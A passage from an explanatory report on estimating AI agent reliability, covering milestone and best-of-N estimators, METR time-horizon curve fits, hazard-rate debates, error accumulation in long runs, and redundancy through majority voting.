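Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone method and expert best-of-N with direct measurement on ten tasks, mostly adapted from GAIA and involving code, logic or arithmetic. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which favours the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted the harder tasks and GPT-3.5 the easier ones. For each task, they made 100 end-to-end runs and 100 attempts at every milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from randomly chosen successful runs by the same model. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step.

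The end-to-end runs received two grades. The strict grade required the right result at every milestone in the right order, while the outcome grade depended only on the final answer.

| Task (milestones) | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a script (2) | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle (3) | 38% | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
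| Folder scavenger hunt (5) | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Volume of freon (2) | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 46% | 58% | 44% | 3% |

The milestone estimates agree well with strict grading, where the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. With outcome grading, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and every estimate was too low. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 runs ended with the right answer without getting every milestone right. The milestone method assigns such runs a probability of zero, so more attempts would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

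The bias is likely to be larger in ordinary work, where the order of steps is often flexible. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a programmer who could fix several bugs in any order. A refund agent might check the policy before finding the purchase, or notice an earlier mistake and correct it. If a milestone counts as passed only when the agent completes it in the prescribed way, these successes are scored as failures.

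The one exception under strict grading, the script task, shows how much the starting position can matter. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting from those solutions gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, but one success in 100 runs is too little evidence to tell which estimate is closer.

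Expert best-of-N was much less accurate. On the doubling task, the model succeeded 96% of the time but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what the formula gives if the expert accepts the top suggestion eight times in a row. Højmark and colleagues explain the error using *importance sampling*, a technique that makes rare events more common and then corrects for the change. The correct weight for each result is its probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. If nearly every continuation makes progress, the weight should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2.

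A low estimate errs on the side of caution when a firm is checking whether its refund agent is reliable enough, but it is dangerous for Phuong and colleagues' purpose because it makes a harmful ability look rarer than it is.

### Later methods

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) studies what a tester can conclude if an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If the assumptions of the milestone method hold, the tester can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of passing all four in a row is at most about 0.006%. Ten failed end-to-end runs would only show, with the same confidence, that this chance is at most 31%.

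That limit applies to one uninterrupted pass through the task. An agent that can retry has a better chance, which depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the largest number of attempts for which the chance of completing the task is still at most 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as an attempt. That number is 169 if a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

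Both figures depend on the assumptions that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that its chance of success in real use is never higher than it was from the prepared start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone test doesn't check the second assumption, which has to hold every time, not just on average. If all of an agent's attempts succeed on 10% of occasions and all fail on the rest, its success rate at every milestone is 10%, but it passes two in a row 10% of the time instead of 1%.

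Two other approaches replace hand-written milestones or expert judgement with sampling methods from statistics. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses *adaptive multilevel splitting*. This method scores each sample, keeps the higher-scoring ones and generates new samples from them, repeating the process until some reach the score that defines the rare event. The estimate is the product of the shares of samples that survive each round, so it still follows the chain rule, but with levels set by the scores. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model to make the event more common, then use importance sampling with the correct weights. They have tested this on two small models. Neither method yet removes the need for end-to-end tests of agents that use real tools.

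A firm can check its component estimates with a modest number of such tests. If the component rates multiply to 80% but only 30 of 50 end-to-end runs succeed, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the firm should look for related failures or differences between the prepared inputs and the real ones.

### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published scores for component abilities and for progress through a long task. Its RepliBench (2025) gives separate scores for abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself without human help. If a system almost never shows a necessary ability, it can almost never do the whole task. High scores on all the abilities prove much less, because four necessary abilities at 80% each give an end-to-end success rate of only 20% if no two ever fail in the same attempt.

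AISI's cybersecurity tests illustrate the difference between reliability on components and on a whole task. AISI uses narrow tasks to test specific skills, and *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks without active defenders, to test complete attacks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt when it had enough tokens. Each of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. Yet the model completed a range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, in only three of ten attempts.

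The open model GLM-5.2 also did better on components. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but only to the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because there are few ranges.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten.

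An average of 16 steps doesn't show how often a model finishes. Each of these hypothetical agents has the same average:

| Agent | Average steps | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops after 16 steps | 16 | 0% |
| Has a 95.3% chance of passing each step it reaches | 16 | 22% |
| Completes all 32 steps in half its runs and none in the rest | 16 | 50% |

The average number of steps completed equals the sum, over all 32 steps, of the share of runs that complete each one. The success rate is the last of those shares. An average of 16 therefore means the success rate is at most 50% and could be zero. Opus 4.6 had never finished the range when AISI reported its average, so "50% of the way" would describe its average progress, not its chance of success.

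According to the published figures, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The overall average combines runs that finished with runs that typically stopped a little past halfway.

Ten runs also leave the success rates very uncertain. The exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the later version finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one didn't finish it.

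A partial score also depends on how the test's designers divide the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone instead. Milestones may contain different numbers of steps, so the same run can get a different percentage on each scale. The refund agent that can't issue the payment scores 90% on a list of ten steps, but 82% if the designer splits the payment into two steps. Steps can also take very different amounts of time, so an agent that completes half of them may not have done half the work.

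Partial scores are most useful for comparing agents that never finish, since their success rates are all zero. AISI could use its average scores to compare models before Mythos Preview completed the range. But the scores depend on how long each run is allowed to continue. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and expected Mythos Preview to improve with more, so some unfinished runs might have gone further under a higher limit.

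An average also doesn't show why an agent stopped. AISI cautions that an agent could stall on a range because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't keep a long task going. Testers can distinguish the two by starting the agent just before the point where it usually stalls. If it gets past that point, the step itself wasn't the obstacle. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network. AISI therefore did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

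## How success falls as tasks get longer

AISI's cyber ranges are single tasks of a fixed length. Researchers predict an agent's success rate at other lengths by testing it on short and long tasks and fitting a curve to the results. The choice of curve matters little near the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, but it matters much more at 99% success, where three reasonable curves through the same 50% point give task lengths from about 37 seconds to ten minutes.

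The curves imply different things about the agent's *hazard rate*, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task if it hasn't failed yet. This rate can stay the same throughout a task, fall as the agent gets past the difficult parts, or rise as mistakes and clutter build up.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a skilled person one second and the longest more than 20 hours. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. If nobody has completed it, a researcher estimates the length. METR then fits this logistic curve to each model's results:

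$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls around it. On a graph of the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, the curve is a straight line. A program picks the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task from a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same two numbers:

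$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To get error bars, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The horizon measures how much human work a task contains, and agents usually finish much faster than people. METR counts only work that can't easily be split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, a refund agent that handles 100 six-minute requests is doing 100 short tasks, not one ten-hour task.

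### Three curves through the same point

The simplest curve assumes a constant hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it for METR's data:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This is the earlier formula for a chain of independent steps, with human minutes in place of steps. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

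The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter κ:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. When κ is 0.6, the hazard rate drops by 24% each time the elapsed length doubles.

The third curve is METR's logistic curve. Its slope is often quoted per doubling of task length, which is β × ln 2. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, β is 0.87, and each doubling cuts the odds of success by 45%. METR's measurements suggest the slope varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% imply a slope of 0.70 per doubling. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons of 11 hours 59 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes imply 0.41.

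The table gives each curve a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about that of Opus 4.6.

| Curve | Success on 1-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 94% | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 86% | 1 h 49 min | 37 s | 20% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling | 90% | 2 h 25 min | 3.6 min | 23% |
| Logistic, slope 0.41 per doubling (Opus 4.6) | 81% | 1 h 10 min | 19 s | 31% |

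All four curves coincide at 12 hours, but the longest 99% horizon is more than 30 times the shortest. The slope matters as much as the type of curve. Using the slope that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6 cuts the logistic curve's estimate of that horizon from 3.6 minutes to 19 seconds.

The constant-hazard curve fits Opus 4.6 badly. It predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, more than three times METR's figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, it predicted 19 minutes and the measured horizon was 15, a difference well within the margin of error.

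In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. He was persuaded because the estimated shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape parameter was around 0.6 for most models and changed little as models improved, while for people it was about 0.37.

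With the 50% horizon fixed at 12 hours, a lower shape parameter raises the success rate on tasks longer than 12 hours and reduces it on shorter ones. A shape of 0.37 gives a 31% success rate on 48-hour tasks, compared with 20% for a shape of 0.6, but it also puts the 99% horizon at about half a second.

Hamilton's comparison did not clearly favour either two-parameter curve. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic estimate, though the round parameters in the table give about one-sixth. He calls horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

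### Why a falling hazard can come from the mix of tasks

METR's curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a shape parameter below 1 even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. A shape below 1 therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 48 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

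| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant hazard, projected from the 1-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 50.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 2 hours | 97.2% | 25.0% | 61.1% | 55.2% |
| 4 hours | 94.4% | 6.3% | 50.3% | 30.4% |
| 8 hours | 89.1% | 0.4% | 44.7% | 9.3% |

The average success rate falls by a quarter over the first hour, but by only about 3% an hour between four and eight hours, because by then the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks and the remaining successes are on easy ones. An agent halfway through a hard task is still as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start.

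Ord's 2025 paper already described this effect in a footnote. He also offered it as a possible explanation for the human results, since METR pooled people of different abilities. These people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would have given a 6% success rate.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. Any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, and any logistic curve with β of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even from tasks that each have a rising one. A logistic curve meets this condition whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because they would produce the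 same curve.

Repeated runs can provide some of the missing information. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of passing a one-hour task twice equals the chance of passing a two-hour task with the same hazard rate once. So if one-hour and two-hour tasks have the same mix of hazard rates, the pass^2 rate on the one-hour tasks should equal the ordinary success rate on the two-hour tasks. In the example above, both are 61.1%. If hazard rates fell during tasks, pass^2 at one hour would match the success rate at some length above two hours, and if they rose, the matching length would be below two hours.

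When Zhao applied this test to METR's runs, no model's 95% interval supported a falling hazard. For each of the five frontier models in METR's first data release, the entire interval indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas constant hazards would make it four times shorter.

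These results don't establish that agents get worse as they work. Human time may instead be a loose measure of how difficult a task is for an AI agent. If the agent can do some kinds of task and not others, whatever their length, its repeated runs on the same task will agree for a reason unrelated to hazards. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 seem to partly fit this pattern, since GPT-5 always solved some of the tasks near its horizon and never solved others. Zhao's test also assumes that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, which METR's data can't confirm. Researchers need to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

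### The dispute over 80% horizons

The spread in difficulty also led to a dispute about how much current agents can do with 80% reliability. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian version of a model from educational testing, which separates the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. The model gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on the task's length and partly on a random component.

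An "80% horizon" can have two meanings. The *typical* horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length. The two are equal at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For example, if an agent has an 80% chance on the average task, it has a 97% chance on a task that is easier by two units of natural log-odds and a 35% chance on one that is harder by the same amount. Its average over the three tasks is 71%.

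Moss calculated a marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15 minutes. He concluded that METR had reported something close to the typical horizon and that its 80% figures were about an order of magnitude too high. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for a firm that has to accept whatever requests arrive.

Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length and never calculates an average difficulty. For the latest model in the analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5, he compared METR's 42 minutes with the two horizons in Moss's model, which were about 110 minutes for the typical definition and about five minutes for the marginal one. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's figure was truly marginal.

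Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also built a Bayesian model using the marginal definition, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. If that factor applied to Opus 4.5, his estimate would be about 17 times Moss's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks without human timings. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings, and the estimates for the rest are rough. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon, while Barry's model treats timed and untimed tasks separately. Moss found this explanation plausible.

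The original accusation against METR therefore fails, but the size of the 80% horizon is still unsettled.

### Why METR doesn't report 99% horizons

In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry tested how much its results depend on modelling choices by trying eleven alternatives to the standard fit. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. He thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on five AI research tasks among them.

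Very short tasks have a surprisingly large influence on the estimated time horizons. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

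One of Barry's alternatives caps the success rate at 99.5%, on the assumption that agents, like people, occasionally fail even trivial tasks. This capped curve predicted results on unseen families of tasks about as well as the standard curve. The standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99.9% horizon of about 0.4 seconds, but under the capped curve no task is short enough for the model to succeed 99.9% of the time. We therefore can't tell from METR's data whether a 99.9% horizon exists.

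Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. A rough correction for these errors changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. Those two figures would put its 99% horizon at about 70 seconds instead of 19, even though the 50% horizon went down. Barry warns that the correction is very uncertain.

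METR holds that 99% horizons "cannot be fit at all" without much larger and cleaner benchmarks, as Kwa put it in January 2026. If graders wrongly rejected 2% of correct work, for example, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Because the curve has only two parameters, results at one end also affect the fit at the other, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails.

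A firm can avoid this extrapolation by testing the agent on tasks of the length it cares about. For ten-minute tasks, the four curves in the table of horizons predict failure rates of 1.0%, 5.2%, 2.4% and 7.3%, or about 3, 16, 7 and 22 failures in 300 different tasks. A test of this size would rule out some of the curves and give the firm the success rate it wanted.

Direct tests are harder for very long tasks. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

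### Studies that find a faster fall

Two studies from 2026 report that success falls faster with length than a constant hazard rate predicts. The larger study, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the basic set-up, average success was 76.3% on tasks estimated to take a human up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

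They compare these results with what a constant hazard would predict by raising the short-task success rate to a power. If long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones, Qwen3 30B's 75.8% success rate on short tasks predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, but its actual rate was 22.2%. Most models, though, do better on long tasks than this calculation predicts.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted for 4 times the length | Predicted for 6 times the length | Long tasks, observed |
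|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 16.0% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 2.3% | 12.1% |

If long tasks are taken to be four times as long as short ones, eight of the ten models did better on them than predicted, and GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse. Measured in human time, the ratio is at least six, because short tasks take people at most five minutes and long ones at least 30. With that ratio, all ten models did better than predicted. Six of the ten did worse than predicted on medium tasks if these are only twice as long as short ones, but the decline then slows. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce that slowdown, so these results give no good reason to think that hazards rise with length.

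Khanal and colleagues' explanation for a faster fall is also mistaken. They argue that failures at different steps are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and that this makes success on the whole task less likely. Positive correlation normally makes it more likely, as with the refund requests that are hard at every step. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time. The upper bound in the paper's appendix would allow at most 75%, so the bound has the wrong sign.

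Success can fall faster than a constant hazard predicts only if the chance of a *first* fatal error is higher on longer tasks or later in them. Errors after that one don't affect the success rate, because the task has already failed. Some of the paper's data point to higher failure rates on longer tasks. The share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, but it fits better with long tasks being harder from the start. They also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

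*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to the experiment Zhao asks for, because each of its synthetic tasks exists in several lengths. The four tasks were tracking account balances, following a changing variable, editing a string of letters, and using a tool to move along a hidden chain of links. Nine models produced 10,664 runs. Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each model on each task. Geometric decline, which means a constant hazard, fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. In most of the others, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped suddenly.

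The hidden-chain task has some of the steepest drops:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

If the hazard were constant, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success rate at eight steps would fall to 76% at 16, but the observed rate was 13%. All the percentages are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, so the individual values are rough. But all three large models fall short of the constant-hazard prediction at 16 steps, and differences between kinds of task can't explain the shortfall here.

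Mittal also reports that the accuracy of individual steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. That doesn't follow if the averages include steps after the first mistake, because Mittal also found that agents rarely recover. An agent with a constant hazard, say a 3% chance of a first mistake at each of 32 steps, would fall from 97% accuracy at the first step to 38% at the last if it got every step wrong after that mistake.

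Long inputs may also contribute to the decline, since models tend to use information less well when they have more text to read. Mittal tested this by giving the agents a shortened history, and success then fell more steeply with the number of steps. Putting all the instructions into a single prompt lowered success at every length, but the decline was about as steep as it was without that change. The shortened history may have left out notes the agents needed, so the first result doesn't show that long inputs are harmless.

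### How errors build up within a run

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with per-step accuracy by judging each update separately. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

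If the accuracy of each step were constant at *p* and the model never corrected itself, the formula for a chain of independent steps would give the number of steps it could complete with success rate *s*:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If every step had the same accuracy, raising it from 99% to 99.9% would extend the 50% horizon, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, from 69 to 693. The real models did much worse than their first-step accuracy suggested. Qwen3-32B got almost every first step right, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

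To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this effect.

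The decline with a correct history raises the chance of a first mistake, so success falls faster than it would under a constant hazard. Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it lowers the success rate only on tasks where the agent could still have recovered, as it often can in office work. For example, a refund agent that has misread a date can check the order again, but it may be less likely to do so if its notes already contain several careless entries.

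*Thinking models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes and could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while its thinking version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Most of the evidence for a rising hazard comes from older models or models that answered directly, so it may have little bearing on the agents that firms use now.

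In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for accumulating errors in more realistic work. Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks, includes three runs of each task by each of 22 models. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. Comparing those runs rules out model ability and task difficulty as explanations for the different outcomes.

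For each task, Lee defined the usual solution path as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by the same family of models. He then measured how much each run's tools overlapped with that set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance in the first half of a run and became statistically significant only about three-quarters of the way through. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call would be unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 18%.

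Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which each departure from the usual path makes the next more likely, until the run fails. The timing fits that account better than it fits a single mistake at the start. But it also fits the reverse order, in which an agent gets into trouble for some other reason and then tries unusual tools to recover. A single detour can also take several calls, which would make unusual calls cluster even if they did no harm. Overlap with the usual path only weakly predicts the outcome, since successful runs were closer to that path in only 60% of the combinations. Lee acknowledges that the data are observational and proposes testing the idea directly by copying a run at the three-quarter mark, steering one copy back towards the usual tools, and comparing how often the two copies succeed.

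## Building a reliable system from unreliable parts

A chain of steps with no backup is never more reliable than its worst step. Other designs can be far more reliable than any of their parts. Some run several copies of a part and take the majority answer, while others check each output and retry when the check finds a mistake. How much either method helps depends on whether failures tend to coincide.

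### The threshold for redundancy

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, and any of them could misfire. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, worked out how to build a dependable machine from such parts. His simplest design runs three copies of a machine and feeds their outputs into a *majority organ*, a part that passes on whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the majority organ itself malfunctions with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

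$$\eta^{*}=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

If the designer repeats this tripling many times and ε is below one-sixth, the error rate settles slightly above ε. With organs that fail 8% of the time, it settles at about 10%. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, which makes the output meaningless. Redundancy therefore works only if the parts are already reliable enough. Even then, a machine with a single output wire can't be more reliable than the last organ on that wire.

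To get past this limit, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of wires and every part with a matching set of copies. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and as "no" if at most 7% do. After each operation, extra parts bring the wires back towards agreement. This works if each part fails less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in roughly 3% of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 does so only a few times in ten billion.

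Von Neumann applied this method to a computer with 2,500 tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, the computer must complete about 14 trillion operations correctly, which requires about 14,000 copies of everything. A quarter more copies would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He considered the method impractical with the technology of his day, but it shows that a part's failure rate need not limit the reliability of the whole.

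Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved a similar result for relays, which are electrically controlled switches. Suppose a relay fails to close 1% of the time when it should close, and closes 1% of the time when it shouldn't. An engineer can put two relays in series, so that both have to close, and connect two such pairs in parallel, so that either pair is enough. This circuit of four relays needs no separate part to count votes, and it fails to close only 0.04% of the time and closes wrongly only 0.02% of the time.

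Both results assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann also assumed that every part fails at the same constant rate, regardless of its inputs and history, and called this assumption unrealistic.

### Majority voting

Suppose three agents each decide whether to approve a refund, each is right 90% of the time, and a program takes the majority decision. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

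Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's failures have a shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in the refund policy. All three agents then fail together on 2% of requests. On the rest, each fails independently about 8.2% of the time, which keeps its overall success rate at 90%. The majority is right 96.1% of the time. Failures with a shared cause are called *common-cause failures*, and adding agents that have the same fault doesn't prevent them.

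| Each component's success rate | 3 copies | 5 copies | 9 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 90%, a fifth of failures shared | 96.1% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 60%, independent | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40%, independent | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

In the second row, no number of copies can get the system above 98%. In the last row, voting makes the system less reliable, because if a component is usually wrong on a two-way choice, the majority vote of its copies is usually wrong too.

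An average success rate above 50% doesn't rule out that last case, because the component can still be usually wrong on some requests. In the earlier example, Agent A always failed on a tenth of its tasks, while Agent B had a 90% chance of success on every task. A majority vote among three copies of Agent B succeeds 97.2% of the time, but with Agent A the rate stays at 90% however many copies vote. More generally, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's failure rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared influences that never push the voters' chance of being right below 50% only slow the improvement.

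The same paper gives a formula for the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as a correlated group's. By this measure, a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *SoK* (2026), a study of systems in which agents trade with one another, applies this kind of reasoning to a buyer who knows only each voter's error rate *e* and the correlation ρ between any two. The buyer can't claim a failure rate below ρ*e*, however many voters there are. In the example with the shared cause, ρ is about 0.18 and *e* is 10%, so the lowest rate the buyer could claim is 1.8%, slightly below the true floor of 2%.

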